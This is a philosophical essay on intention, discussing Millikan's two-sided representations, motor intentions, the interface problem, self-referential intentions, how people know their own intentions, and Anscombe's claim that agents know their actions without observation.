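Millikan explains representation through proper functions. The proper function of a type of thing is, roughly, what things of that type have done that explains why they continue to be reproduced. A thing may rarely perform its proper function. The eyeblink reflex has the function of keeping objects out of the eye, although most blinks keep nothing out. A representation is directive if it has the proper function of guiding whatever uses it to bring about what it represents. It is descriptive if using it as a guide works as it should only when a certain condition holds. A belief that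 there is an umbrella in the cupboard helps someone stay dry, in the way beliefs are supposed to help, only if the umbrella is there.

When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to it. The call directs them to come and eat, and it also describes the place as having food, because coming does them no good if there is none. Millikan assumes that the call moves the chicks directly, without their first forming a belief about food and combining it with a desire to eat. She therefore thinks that two-sided representations like this one are more primitive than beliefs and desires, and not just combinations of the two. An animal that stores facts without acting on them at once, or has goals it does not yet know how to achieve, must be able to combine facts and goals by reasoning.

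Millikan's theory gives a different result from Ward's for the thermostat. People go on making thermostats because the closed switch brings on the heating, which is useful only if the room is cold. On Millikan's theory, the closed switch therefore seems both to direct the heating to come on and to describe the room as cold, much as the hen's food call both directs and describes. Ward would treat the switch as a trigger because it works in only one way. They differ because Millikan looks at why such switches exist, while Ward looks at what the switch could do in other circumstances.

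Millikan suggests that human intentions are probably two-sided too. The traveller's intention to go to New York leads her to book a train, and she also relies on it when she declines a dinner in Washington because she will be away. Millikan argues that if her brain already represents what she is going to do, it would be wasteful to store the same information in a separate belief. Unlike the hen's call, the intention would have the same content on both sides. Millikan offers this as a hypothesis about how brains work, so analysing the word "intention" could not settle it.

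The argument from economy is weak evidence for this hypothesis, because brains do not always reuse a representation when they could. In motor control, for example, Shea describes a forward model that uses a command to compute a separate prediction of the command's result. He regards the command here as purely directive and the prediction as descriptive. The traveller's brain might similarly use her intention to produce a separate belief.

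Artiga (2014), in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, raises a more general objection to Millikan, whose theory is teleosemantic, meaning that it explains content through functions. Artiga argues that if such a theory treats simple representations as two-sided, it must treat all representations that way. This would undermine Millikan's contrast between the hen's call and a belief or desire. Even if Artiga is right, the chicks' behaviour still gives us reason to distinguish a signal that produces action directly from one that does so through reasoning, and a different theory of content could explain that distinction.

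### Pacherie's three levels of intention

A single action can involve several directive states at different levels of detail. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie distinguishes distal, proximal and motor intentions.

Suppose a woman decides during a morning meeting to have tea when it ends. She now has a distal intention, which represents the action as a whole in concepts she could put into words and can leave open which mug she will use. Like the intentions Bratman described, it settles what she will do and leads her to plan. When the meeting ends and she sees a mug of tea on the table, she forms a proximal intention to drink from that mug now. This intention fits her plan to the situation in front of her, so its content depends on perception as well as concepts. It also helps her check, while she acts, whether the action is going as she intended.

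A motor intention represents the movement in much greater detail, including the path of the hand, the shape of the grip and the force of the lift. It has a format suited to controlling the body, and she could not put most of its content into words. It also works much faster than deliberation, so her fingers can adjust to the handle before she notices any need to adjust them. The three kinds of intention can operate together, so she may still be carrying out her decision to have tea while a motor intention closes her fingers around the handle.

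Distal and proximal intentions easily pass Ward's test, because each could lead to many different movements. A motor intention passes only if it can reach its outcome in more than one way, such as by producing a firm grip with whatever fingers are available. A state that could only contract a particular muscle would fail. It is also not obvious that motor intentions are intentions, because they do not guide the woman's reasoning about what to do.

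### How a thought selects a movement

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, argue that motor representations represent outcomes, as intentions do, but are not intentions. In some experiments they review, researchers kept the outcome the same and changed the movement. For example, a subject might grasp an object with ordinary pliers, which requires closing the hand, or with reverse pliers, which requires opening it. Other researchers kept the movement the same and changed the outcome, as when an animal grasps food either to eat it or to put it somewhere. In both kinds of experiment, some signals from the motor system depended on the outcome rather than the movement.

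These results show that the motor system carries information about outcomes. Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that it also represents them, because it uses this information to plan and monitor movements. For example, the best way to grasp a heavy frying pan depends on whether one is going to carry it or empty it. The motor system also has to predict the results of its commands, and because a human hand can move in more than 20 independent ways, predicting every joint separately would take a lot of computation. This is a good reason to expect representations of outcomes, though a less direct one than an experiment in which researchers changed such a state and observed a different outcome.

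Butterfill and Sinigaglia distinguish content from format to explain why motor representations are not intentions. A line on a map and a set of written directions may represent the same route in different formats. We can often tell formats apart by which tasks they make easier. The map makes it easier to reverse the route or count how often it crosses a river, but the written directions may be easier to turn into a list of landmarks.

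Similar evidence suggests that motor representations have a format of their own. The time people take to imagine moving an object is closely related to the time they take to move it. Imagining grasping a cup also takes more effort when its handle is at an awkward angle. Butterfill and Sinigaglia take these findings to indicate that imagining an action and performing it share a motor format. They hold that intentions, by contrast, have a sentence-like format, which allows them to be premises and conclusions in practical reasoning.

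This creates the interface problem. When the woman intends to pick up the mug, her motor system must prepare to grasp it rather than push it away. In *Twin Interface Problems*, Butterfill says that two outcomes match if one would normally cause or constitute the other, at least in part. Closing her fingers around the handle matches picking up the mug because it is part of picking it up. Her intention and her motor representation match too regularly to be luck, but if practical reasoning cannot use motor representations, she cannot have matched them by reasoning from one to the other.

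Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose that part of an intention can refer to an outcome by deferring to a motor representation of it. Someone who points to a line on a map and says "go that way" lets the line determine which route she means. Similarly, the woman might intend to "do that" to the mug, where a motor representation of grasping determines what "that" refers to. Her intention and her motor representation would then have to match. But she can also push or tap the mug, so her intention can defer to a representation of grasping only if something has already selected that representation. The proposal explains what her intention refers to, but not how it selects a movement.

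Pacherie and Myrto Mylopoulos instead suggest that motor schemas connect the two. A motor schema is a general pattern for performing a kind of action, which people acquire when they learn the action and which can be filled in to suit the situation. Having a concept of grasping that one can act on would then involve a link to the schema for grasping. This explains why someone who has never learned to juggle can intend to juggle but cannot just start. Critics reply that the link must still translate a concept into a motor format, which the proposal was supposed to avoid.

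*On the Interface Between Action Concepts and Intentions to Act* (Zipoli Caiani and Ferretti, 2021) also discusses concepts of actions that a person can carry out. On one version of this idea, the motor system helps to represent such concepts, so an intention that includes them is already partly in a motor format. Intentions to perform familiar actions like grasping would then need no translation, but the idea fits less well with a distal intention such as the traveller's plan to see a musical, which involves no particular movement.

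Another possibility is to accept translation between formats. *The skill of translating thought into action* argues that recent evidence contradicts several of Butterfill and Sinigaglia's assumptions, including their rejection of such translation. People translate between formats when they read written directions and draw the route on a map, so a difference in format cannot by itself make translation impossible. We lack an account of how the brain does this for movement, and experiments are more likely to supply one than further analysis of what an intention is. The account must show how an intention selects a state that represents grasping, but if Ward is right that motoneurons do not represent outcomes, it need not match the intention to anything in them.

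## The difference between representing an action and representing an intention

A woman who intends to open a window has a mental state that represents opening it. She may also believe that she will open it, and she may know that she intends to. She could express any of these three states by saying "I'm going to open the window", so their different contents are easy to confuse.

"To open the window" is the content of a directive representation. If a woman thinks "I will open the window", she represents a future fact, which a bystander could also state about her. If she thinks "I intend to open the window", she represents her own present mental state. This thought is therefore a second-order representation, and it requires some grasp of what intending is.

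Suppose the time in question is this evening. The table gives the conditions for each content and a case in which it fails.

| Content | Satisfied or true if | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| "To open the window" | She opens the window | She stumbles against the catch and knocks the window open. She did intend to open it, and it is true that she would, but she has not carried out the directive. |
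| "I will open the window" | She opens the window, for whatever reason | The sash sticks. The prediction is false, although she did intend to open the window. |
| "I intend to open the window" | She now intends to open it | Her husband has left a note telling her to open the window. She will read it and do so, but she hasn't read it yet and has no such intention. |

Suppose a prediction and a directive both represent a woman opening a window. If she opens it, the prediction is true. If the sash sticks, both fail, but only the prediction was a mistaken belief. The case is harder to classify if she stumbles and opens the window by accident. One could say that the directive is satisfied by luck even though she did not carry it out. Philosophers disagree about such cases because some think that an intention represents its own part in producing the action.

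### Expressing an intention without describing it

"I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention. Anscombe used this pair to show that grammar does not distinguish the two. Neither sentence mentions a mental state. Someone who says she is going to take a walk expresses her intention by talking about a walk, much as someone who says "It's raining" expresses a belief by talking about the weather.

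Anscombe used "prediction" broadly, to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future. One sentence can have several of these functions. When a doctor tells a patient, in front of the nurse, that the nurse will take him to the operating theatre, the doctor informs the patient, gives the nurse an order and may also express his own decision.

She also noted two ways in which "I'm going for a walk" can be false. The speaker may be lying, with no intention of going, or may intend to go and then not go. If the sentence only described the speaker's state of mind, staying at home could not make it false. Someone can even express an intention while predicting the opposite. A prisoner who expects torture may say "I am not going to talk" to express his resolve, while believing that he will. He does not contradict himself, as he would if both were predictions.

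In *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention*, Moran and Stone (2009) point out that the first item in Anscombe's threefold division was the expression of an intention rather than the state of having one. They argue that this choice matters because it allowed her to ask what would justify the speaker's words without first finding an intention in the speaker's mind. But she thought an agent could have an intention without being able to express it, as a cat does when it stalks a bird.

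### Intentions that refer to themselves

Gilbert Harman argued in 1976 that intending an action means intending to do it because of that very intention. John Searle defended a similar view in *Intentionality* (1983). On this view, if the woman at the window intends to open it, she intends that this intention will lead her to open it. If Harman and Searle are right, nobody can intend an action without representing an intention.

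Their main support comes from deviant causation, in which an intention causes the intended result in the wrong way. In an example Searle took from Roderick Chisholm, a man intends to kill his uncle. As he drives to his uncle's house, the thought of the murder agitates him so much that he drives badly and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. His intention helped cause the death, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows he could let go. The thought unnerves him, and his grip loosens.

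The nephew has not carried out his intention, even though the killing he intended has taken place. Searle inferred that the content of an intention must include more than the action. But self-reference alone does not exclude the accident, because the nephew's intention did cause him to kill his uncle. Searle therefore also required the earlier intention to produce an "intention in action", which a person has while acting. The nephew had no intention in action to kill anyone when his car hit the pedestrian. One could also say that the death did not follow his plan, which was to reach the house first.

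Appealing to the plan does not help with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. The shaking doesn't depart from his plan, since it happens when he meant it to and he had no intermediate steps in mind. Some philosophers say his shaking is unintentional because the intention does not guide it. For instance, he might go on shaking after he had decided to stop. Others, including Anscombe, think no causal condition will separate the right way for an intention to cause an action from the wrong way. Guidance seems to me the more promising answer, but it is a relation between the intention and the movement, and the man doesn't have to represent it.

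Critics such as Alfred Mele reject the step from deviant causation to self-referential content. We can distinguish what an intention represents from what it takes to carry it out. If butter is on a shopper's list and a packet falls from a shelf into his basket, he has not followed the list, but it does not follow that the list should have read "butter, because of this list". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, describing someone who intends to skip breakfast and then misses it because she forgets. She does not skip breakfast intentionally, but her intention is fulfilled. By the same reasoning, the woman who stumbles against the catch satisfies her intention without carrying it out.

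Self-referential content also seems to demand too much of children and animals. A toddler can intend to get a biscuit before he can think about intentions and their effects. Searle could reply that an intention refers to itself only in the sense that it figures in its own conditions of satisfaction, so the toddler need not think about it. This makes the view easier to believe but gives up most of what was distinctive about it. If the toddler doesn't have to represent his intention as an intention, the self-reference is a fact about when we count him as having succeeded.

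The concept of intention might also enter the content if some actions are essentially intentional. Anscombe apparently thought that some are, perhaps including paying, hiring and marrying. Someone who intends to marry might then have to represent marrying as something done intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people can do even these things unintentionally. In any case, the argument would not apply to opening a window or reaching for a biscuit.

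### Knowing an intention by making up one's mind

If an intention does not represent itself, a person who knows what she intends has a further representation of that intention, and we need to explain how she gets it. Even philosophers who think that people know their intentions without observation, but not their actions, need this explanation. Vierkant says it seems obvious, before any theory, that I learn what someone else intends by watching her behaviour and inferring the state behind it. In my own case, I make up my mind, and I then both have the intention and know that I have it.

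Gareth Evans made an influential observation about belief, which Conlan, Merlo and Wright quote in *Eyes Directed Outwards*. If someone asks whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider the same facts about the world as if he had asked whether there will be one, rather than looking into my mind. Philosophers call this feature of self-knowledge transparency. Richard Moran traced it to deliberation, arguing that people can say what they believe because it is up to them what to believe. This idea extends naturally to intention. When a friend asks a woman whether she intends to come to dinner, she can think about the dinner, decide to go, and answer yes.

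This works less well when she has already decided. Suppose she chose a month ago to go to New York, and her sister asks whether she still intends to. If she deliberates afresh, she may decide to stay at home, and her answer will report the new decision, not the intention her sister asked about. Nishi Shah and David Velleman had raised the same difficulty about belief, arguing that a person who wants to know whether she already believes something should not begin by reopening the question.

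Matthew Boyle defends Moran by arguing that deliberative self-knowledge is fundamental, because it is available to anyone who can make assertions and give reasons for them. In Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), Alex Byrne replies that it may be only a special case of a more general way of knowing one's mind that also covers beliefs a person simply recalls. The traveller's knowledge of last month's decision is a good reason to look for a more general account.

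### Byrne's rule

Byrne proposes that people know their own minds by inference from premises about the world. For belief, the inference runs:

p
Therefore, I believe that p.

Anyone who infers from a premise that they believe it is right, because nobody can reason from a premise without believing it. The argument looks terrible only because any given person does not believe most truths. The conclusion is true even when the premise is false. If a man expects to meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told him so, and he concludes that he believes he will meet one, he is right even if he never does.

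Intention needs a different premise. Byrne considers "Doing A is the best option", but someone mixing a drink may know that she intends to pour the vodka before the orange juice while thinking that either order would be equally good. He settles on:

I will do A
Therefore, I intend to do A.

He argues that people do not normally infer what they will do from what they intend to do. A woman who has often failed to do what she intended would be rash to infer from her intention to go to dinner that she will go. An observer with the same evidence would hesitate to draw that conclusion, but she doesn't hesitate once she has decided to go.

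The rule has exceptions. The marathon runner believes that she will wear down her sneakers, and a bomber pilot attacking a factory may believe that he will kill civilians nearby, but neither concludes that they intend to. Adding "intentionally" to the premise does not handle every case, because someone can intend to trip unintentionally and try to do so by walking while looking at the sky. Byrne says that people do not apply the rule when they think that their belief about what they will do rests on good evidence, as the runner knows hers does. This also explains why the rule works only for oneself. If I believe that André will step on an ant, I have evidence for it, and he probably does not intend to.

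Kieran Setiya developed a similar account independently, but he denies that the step from "I will" to "I intend" is an inference. Sarah Paul's objection applies to both versions. According to a handout from a 2015 MIT seminar on self-knowledge, she argues that people are most likely to say "I intend" when they are not prepared to say "I will". A driver may say, "I intend to get gas on my way home, although I might forget." The driver knows what she intends, but she does not accept that she will get gas, which is where Byrne's and Setiya's accounts both start.

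This is the most serious difficulty for the rule. Byrne could say that such cases are unusual and that people know those intentions in some other way, but then the rule would not be the general account he wanted. Paul's alternative starts from the decision, which the driver can remember whether or not she trusts herself to act on it. This explains the driver's case well, but it fits less well with intentions formed on the spur of the moment, without a decision people could later recall.

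### Inner perception

People may instead detect their intentions through an internal mechanism, roughly as they detect objects with their senses. The forgetful driver and the traveller who decided a month ago would then present no special problem, because each has an intention to detect. But as Byrne complains, perceptual models often offer little more than the claim that mental states affect us through some such mechanism.

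His main argument against them is that a breakdown of the mechanism could leave a person able to reason normally and understand other people, but having to learn her own intentions by watching what she did. Sydney Shoemaker called this imagined condition "self-blindness", and it does not seem to exist. There also seem to be no people who know their beliefs in the ordinary way but can discover their desires only from their behaviour. Byrne concludes that self-knowledge needs only the general abilities people use to know and reason about other things.

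The argument is strong against a wholly separate mechanism but weaker against one that shares most of its parts with ordinary reasoning, since damage to that mechanism would also affect ordinary reasoning. A person with a mild defect might also interpret her own behaviour well enough that nobody would notice the defect.

Byrne also quotes a remark by Anscombe that counts against the comparison with perception. When people remember having meant to do something, they recall at most "a few scanty items", and sometimes they are ready to say "I meant to" without even a mental picture that the words describe. This makes it hard to believe that people inspect their intentions, but it does not rule out an unconscious mechanism.

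Another complaint is that detection leaves out the agent's part in intending. *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (Gertler 2018) defends empiricism, the view that knowledge of one's own attitudes rests on empirical justification. Opponents say that empiricism turns people into "mere observers of a passing cognitive show", although believing and intending are things people do for reasons. I think this complaint confuses deciding with knowing that one has decided. A speaker hears her own words, but she is still the one saying them.

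### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers holds that people know their own intentions by interpretation, much as they know other people's. They have more evidence in their own case, because they are aware of their inner speech and mental images as well as their behaviour and circumstances. The interpretation is so quick that they do not notice it, so their knowledge seems direct.

Some of his evidence comes from patients in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In one case, Michael Gazzaniga showed the word "walk" only to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient got up, and when Gazzaniga asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not received the instruction. It seems to have produced a plausible intention to explain his movement, and the patient gave no sign of guessing.

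The difficulty for Carruthers is that people often know what they intend before they have done anything they could interpret. A woman lying awake may decide to leave her job and know at once that she intends to. Carruthers can say that she interprets her inner speech, such as the words "I'm going to leave". But those words could express a decision, a gloomy prediction or a rehearsal of what she might tell a friend. Her earlier thoughts and feelings might help her choose between these readings, but she doesn't seem to have to choose. The patient's answer shows that people can mistake self-interpretation for direct knowledge, but not that they have no other way of knowing what they intend.

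### Separate evidence for each

Whichever of these accounts is right, an agent can represent an action without representing its intention to perform it. The premotor state that leads a monkey to grasp objects in different ways may represent grasping, but that is no reason to think the monkey represents itself as intending to grasp. The toddler reaching for a biscuit may have no thoughts about intentions at all. An agent can also represent itself as having an intention that it does not have. The patient apparently represented himself as intending to fetch a drink, although no such intention had made him stand up.

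Evidence that an agent represents an action is therefore not evidence that it represents an intention, or vice versa. If an internal state passes Ward's test, we have reason to think that it represents an action. To show that the agent also represents its intentions, we would need evidence that it distinguishes intending to do something from, for example, expecting to do it. And when a person or language model says "I intend to", we still have to find out whether a state with that content is guiding what they do.

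## Anscombe's case for knowledge without observation

A woman who has decided to open a window knows what she intends. Anscombe held that once the woman is pushing up the sash, she also knows without observation that she is opening the window. This claim concerns what is happening to the window as well as what the woman has in mind, so explaining how people know their intentions is not enough to support it.

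### The argument in steps

Anscombe never set out her case as a list of premises, and its parts lie far apart in *Intention*. Put in order, with her section numbers, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Intentional actions are those to which a certain question "Why?" applies, one that asks for a reason for acting (§5).
2. The question does not apply if the agent can truthfully answer, "I was not aware I was doing that." So anyone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing, under the description in question (§6).
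3. People know some facts about themselves without observation, such as the position of their limbs (§8).
4. The question does not apply if the agent knows what she is doing only because she has noticed it. A pedestrian may notice that she is setting off the traffic lights as she crosses a road, but she has no reason for setting them off (§8).
5. Intentional actions are therefore among the things that an agent knows without observation, and she can say what she is doing without looking to see (§§8 and 28).
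6. What she knows in this way is what is actually happening, not merely what she intends (§§29–32).
7. She can know this because her knowledge is practical, or "the cause of what it understands" (§§45–48).

As Ludwig notes, Anscombe introduced the notion of knowledge without observation while describing involuntary movements, to which the question "Why?" does not apply. She could not just call them involuntary, because that word is as hard to explain as "intentional". Instead, she described them as movements that a man knows about without observation but whose cause he cannot know without observation, such as the jerk of his leg as he falls asleep. By contrast, a man who opens the door because someone has knocked has to hear the knock to know about it, but on Anscombe's view he knows without observation that he is opening the door because of it.

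Speaks finds a definition of intentional action in these sections. On this definition, someone does a thing intentionally if he knows without observation both that he is doing it and what is causing him to do it. Speaks thinks it fails. A dizzy man may feel himself falling, and feel the dizziness making him fall, without falling intentionally. A man who deceives himself about his motives acts intentionally without knowing why. The definition also seems to get the order of explanation wrong. If a man can say without looking that he is walking to the fridge, that is surely because he is walking there intentionally.

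Anscombe's main claim could still be true despite these objections. One can hold that everyone who acts intentionally knows without observation what he is doing, but not define intentional action by this knowledge. The claim then needs other support, because it is no longer true by definition.

### What the example of limb position can show

Anscombe wrote that when a man knows his knee is bent, "nothing shews him the position of his limbs", because he doesn't treat any sensation as a sign of it. Yin defends this claim, arguing that people have sensations of position but do not use them as clues. According to *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, the example came from Anscombe's mentor, Ludwig Wittgenstein, and she extended it to intention.

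Physiologists call people's awareness of their limbs proprioception and usually count it as one of the senses. If they are right, a man perceives that his knee is bent, and the example does not illustrate knowledge without observation. Tang (2022) contrasts this "sixth-sense" view with Anscombe and McDowell's view that people know the position of their limbs without perceiving it. He warns that the word "proprioception" suggests perception, which is the point in dispute.

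Even if Anscombe is right about limbs, knowledge of their position is a poor model for knowledge of actions. Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'*, argues that she needed the example only to mark out her subject without using words like "intended" or "voluntary". Knowing that a knee is bent does not help to bend it, whereas practical knowledge would. McDowell thinks the two kinds of knowledge are more closely connected, because people know the position of their limbs without observation partly through their ability to move them, but he accepts that this knowledge does not cause what is known. Knowledge of limbs is also limited to the body, while most actions extend beyond it. Anscombe can safely conclude from the example only that a person may know something about himself without reading it off a separate sign.

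### Writing with closed eyes and painting a wall yellow

Suppose a woman closes her eyes and writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard. She can say what she is writing and will almost always be right. She doesn't work out the words from the movements of her hand, which she could hardly describe. Yet what she claims to know is partly a fact about the board, because no words appear there if the chalk has stopped leaving marks.

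Painting a wall yellow makes the problem plainer, because it seems that one has to see a wall to know its colour. The painter's success depends on what is in the tin and on whether the wall takes the paint, and Anscombe did not think the painter could know these things just by intending to paint. In a passage that Schwenkler quotes, Anscombe allowed that people rely on observation, inference or hearsay to know how things are and what will happen if they act in certain ways. The painter may know from the label that the paint is yellow, and from experience that brushing it on will turn the wall yellow. But Anscombe held that once the painter is brushing it on for that purpose, she knows without observation that she is painting the wall yellow.

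A visitor who had read the label could infer that the wall is turning yellow from the fact that the painter is brushing on paint that turns walls yellow. One might reply that the painter makes the same inference, but she reasoned in the opposite direction, from the yellow wall she wanted to something she could do with a brush. She used what she knew about the paint to decide how to act, and did not have to use it again to find out what she was doing.

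This is a difference between the painter and the visitor, but it doesn't protect the painter from error. If the shop has put green paint in the tin and she isn't looking at the wall, she will believe she is painting it yellow while she paints it green. Anything she knows about the wall without observing it now depends on the reliability of earlier observations, her own or someone else's.

### The proposal that there are two objects of knowledge

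Anscombe raised a difficulty herself: "How can one speak of two different knowledges of exactly the same thing?" Perhaps the painter knows only her intention without looking, and has to look, as the visitor does, to know the result.

The inference from two ways of knowing to two objects is weak. Moran points out that Anscombe's own example of limbs counts against it, because a man can know that his knee is bent by looking or without looking, and nobody concludes that he knows about two different things. The proposal could still be true even if this argument fails, but Anscombe tried to show that nothing inside the agent could be the first object.

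An intention is not just a conscious thought, since a man can say to himself "I hereby intend to be honest" as a joke, without intending to be honest. Anscombe called it "a mad account" to say that the painter knows an act of will, and that the movement of the painter's arm and the colour of the wall merely follow it. The only sense she could give to willing something to happen was staring at an object and willing it to move, which is not what a painter does.

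The view that the object is instead the bodily movement that starts everything else faces a problem, because people often know much less about their movements than about what they achieve by them. Speaks mentions shooting a basketball and swimming butterfly, which people can know they are doing with little idea of how they do it. Anscombe observed that the only thing an agent clearly knows she is doing may be something at a distance from her.

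Anscombe's list of candidates is incomplete, as Speaks notes. She did not consider that an intention might be a brain state that gets its content from its relations to other states and to the world. Many philosophers now hold a view like this, and none of her arguments rules it out. So she has not shown that there is nothing inside the agent to know, and her case depends more on what she says about actions themselves.

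Anscombe sums up her view as "I do what happens." She was rejecting the idea that a person always "does", in a special inner sense, whatever he thinks he is doing. That idea would protect the agent's knowledge from error, since a man who thinks he is moving his toe would be moving it in that sense even if the toe stayed still. Schwenkler explains that intentional action would then no longer be part of the world that other people can see. For Anscombe, if the toe doesn't move, the man isn't moving it. And when a woman pushes up a sash, the opening of the window is what she does, rather than a further event that follows it. If someone in the next room asks what the noise is and she answers "Opening the window", her answer is true only if the window is opening.

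*What am I and What am I doing?* connects Anscombe's slogan "I do what happens" with another of her doctrines, that the word "I" does not refer to anything. On this reading, nobody can fully understand the slogan while taking "I" to name the speaker. If so, the slogan is much harder to accept than it looks.

Even on the plainer reading, the slogan covers only what the woman's claim is about, not how she knows it is true. A defender of the two-objects proposal could agree that she does what happens, but say that she knows what happens by combining her awareness of her intention with what she sees and feels. Anscombe needed to explain how an agent could know about an event in the world without deriving that knowledge from it.

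### "The cause of what it understands"

Anscombe's explanation begins with someone who directs the construction of a building that he never sees. He gets no reports, so he must imagine everything and settle it in the right order as he gives instructions. She admitted that his imagination would have to be superhuman. A passer-by finds out how many windows the building has by counting them, but the director knows because he decided how many there would be and gave the orders. She called his knowledge of what is done "practical knowledge".

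Aquinas, from whom she took the phrase "the cause of what it understands", used this idea mainly to explain how God knows the world. People normally learn about a thing because it affects them. Aquinas thought that nothing outside God could affect God, and that God must therefore know created things by knowing what he has the power to make. He compared this with an architect's knowledge, which sets the standard for the house, unlike a visitor's knowledge, which has to match the house.

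Schwenkler finds three conditions in Aquinas that make thought practical to different degrees. The thought may be about something the thinker could produce, be about how to produce it, or aim at actually producing it. A builder who works out how someone could build a certain house, merely because the question interests him, meets the first two conditions but not the third. Schwenkler thinks the third matters most in an agent's knowledge of her action. Suppose someone has pushed a man down a grassy bank, and the man could stop himself but is enjoying the slide. He knows that he is sliding, and the slide is in his power, but his knowledge is not practical because he is not using it to make himself slide.

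The view that practical knowledge is only the formal cause of an action, uniting an agent's movements as means and ends, leaves out the aim of producing something. Anscombe supported that view with a comparison to writing. Chalk marks make up a word only because they have a meaning, and similarly, movements make up an action only because the agent makes some of them for the sake of others. To show that more is needed, Schwenkler uses Wittgenstein's example of leaves blowing in the wind that say to themselves, "Now I'll go this way ... now I'll go that way." The leaves might even think of one turn as a means to the next. But Schwenkler argues that thinking so would not make it one, because the wind moves the leaves and their thoughts don't affect where they go.

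So an agent's thought can unite her movements as means and ends only if it also affects how she moves. We can check whether it does by asking how she would respond to learning that she was wrong. If the man at the pump is poisoning the household intentionally, and someone tells him that the poison is too old to work, he will probably be annoyed or look for a fresh supply, but if he hears that his arm's shadow no longer looks like a face, he will go on pumping as before. In Aristotle's terms, this influence is efficient causation, like the blow that fells a tree, except that it continues throughout the action instead of only starting it. Schwenkler leaves open whether this influence consists only of dispositions to correct mistakes. If it does, Anscombe's account is closer than she would have liked to theories on which intentional action is behaviour with the right mental causes.

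Moran is more concerned with how practical knowledge makes an action the one it is. At any moment a huge number of statements about a person are true, and an onlooker asked what the person is doing will usually choose the same ones the person would. Velleman imagined an absent-minded man who, while out walking, suddenly cannot say what he is doing. The man can see the street and feel his legs moving, so he knows plenty of facts about himself. Moran thinks he lacks whatever would enable him to say which of them describes what he is doing.

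In an earlier book, Moran argued that people normally answer the question of what they are doing by considering what there is reason to do. The painter can say that she is painting the wall yellow because that is what she has decided to do, for reasons she endorses. This explains her authority about what her action is, but it explains less well how she can be right about the wall, because a reason for making a wall yellow is not evidence that it is turning yellow. Moran sees a related gap in Anscombe's argument. He thinks her comparisons with orders and shopping lists bear most directly on what an agent is going to do, but the cases she wanted to explain concern what the agent is doing now.

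### When the action fails

Suppose there is a hole in the pipe between the pump and the house. The man at the pump says he is replenishing the water supply, but the water is running into the ground. He seems to have a false belief, formed in the same way he would have formed a true one.

Anscombe first tried to remove the difficulty by comparing statements of this kind with orders. Hubbs (2016), in *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands*, retells her story of a doctor who orders a soldier to clench his teeth. The soldier takes out his false teeth and hands them over. His lack of teeth makes the order impossible to obey, but it doesn't contradict the order, as "Do not clench your teeth" would. Likewise, Anscombe suggested, mentioning the hole in the pipe doesn't contradict the man at the pump, but saying "Oh, no, you aren't" and setting off to break the pipe with a pickaxe would.

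Anscombe was not satisfied with this comparison, because an order is not a piece of knowledge. She kept from it a remark she credited to Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil, that in such cases the mistake is in the performance and not in the judgement. If a man says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B, he has pressed the wrong button, and the remedy is to press the right one. She even wrote that the woman at the blackboard would have had the same knowledge if the words had not appeared. Read literally, this would mean that someone can know she is writing words that she is not writing. Ozaltun argues that the passage doesn't conflict with "I do what happens". Schwenkler likewise holds that Anscombe could not have meant it literally, since elsewhere she called the pumper's statement untrue if the pipe has a hole in it.

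Schwenkler accepts Adrian Haddock's view that, in these cases, although *the* mistake is in the performance, *a* mistake is in the judgement. This seems right, because whether a man should correct his words or his conduct is a separate question from whether his belief is true. If he presses the wrong button, it is his action that he should correct, but he also didn't know what he was doing.

Michael Thompson offers a different defence, based on the unfinished form of the verb. Someone can be crossing a road without ever reaching the other side, and Thompson argues that what an agent knows always has this form. If a hydrogen bomb goes off while the water is still on its way to the house, the man at the pump never replenishes the supply, but he was replenishing it and knew that he was. Haddock applies the same idea to the woman at the blackboard. If she could see that her chalk had given out,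 she would pick up another piece, and while doing so she would still be writing "I am a fool".

Sebastian Rödl reaches a similar view from an account of practical reasoning. If such reasoning ends in an action, as Aristotle and Anscombe thought, then someone who concludes that she should paint the wall is, in the basic case, already painting it for the reasons she has considered. Her thought and her action would then be so closely connected that she would not need observation to get from one to the other. But Rödl also says that a human will depends on conditions it does not bring about, and the painter's reasoning cannot ensure that those conditions hold.

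The progressive form of the verb handles interruptions well, since "he is replenishing the supply" can be true of a man who never finishes. It helps less when the pipe has a hole in it, because then the man has not merely failed to finish, and nothing he does is sending water to the house. Anscombe remarked that people who can see the water pouring out of the hole say only as a joke that he is replenishing the supply. The progressive helps even less if the pipe is sound but the man has chosen the wrong pump and is filling another house's cistern.

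Hubbs tries to find something that the agent knows even when her action is failing. He says that she knows what her goal is and that she is pursuing it, but needs observation to know whether the pursuit is going well. This makes her knowledge secure but has a serious drawback, because "I am pursuing the goal of filling the cistern" is very close to "I am trying to fill the cistern", and Hubbs agrees that Anscombe did not want to reduce the agent's knowledge to knowledge of trying.

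If agents can be wrong about what they are doing, they can also be right by luck. Schwenkler describes a man who sees one pump, assumes it supplies the party chiefs' house, and sets to work. He doesn't know that an identical pump nearby supplies another house, and he might just as easily have used that one. His belief that he is filling the chiefs' cistern is true, and he would change what he was doing if he found out it was false. He is filling the cistern intentionally, but he doesn't seem to know that he is, because he is right only by chance. Schwenkler concludes that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it.

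The example doesn't depend on requiring certainty for knowledge. Schwenkler allows that the man might know what he was doing if nine pumps out of ten supplied the right house. He argues that we ordinarily require less reliability for intentional action than for knowledge, so it is implausible to object that luck makes the action less intentional to the same extent as it makes the belief less well founded. For instance, a player who makes one difficult shot in three can sink the ball intentionally, though nobody would say that he knew, as it left his hand, that he was sinking it.

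### Perception as a guide and perception as evidence

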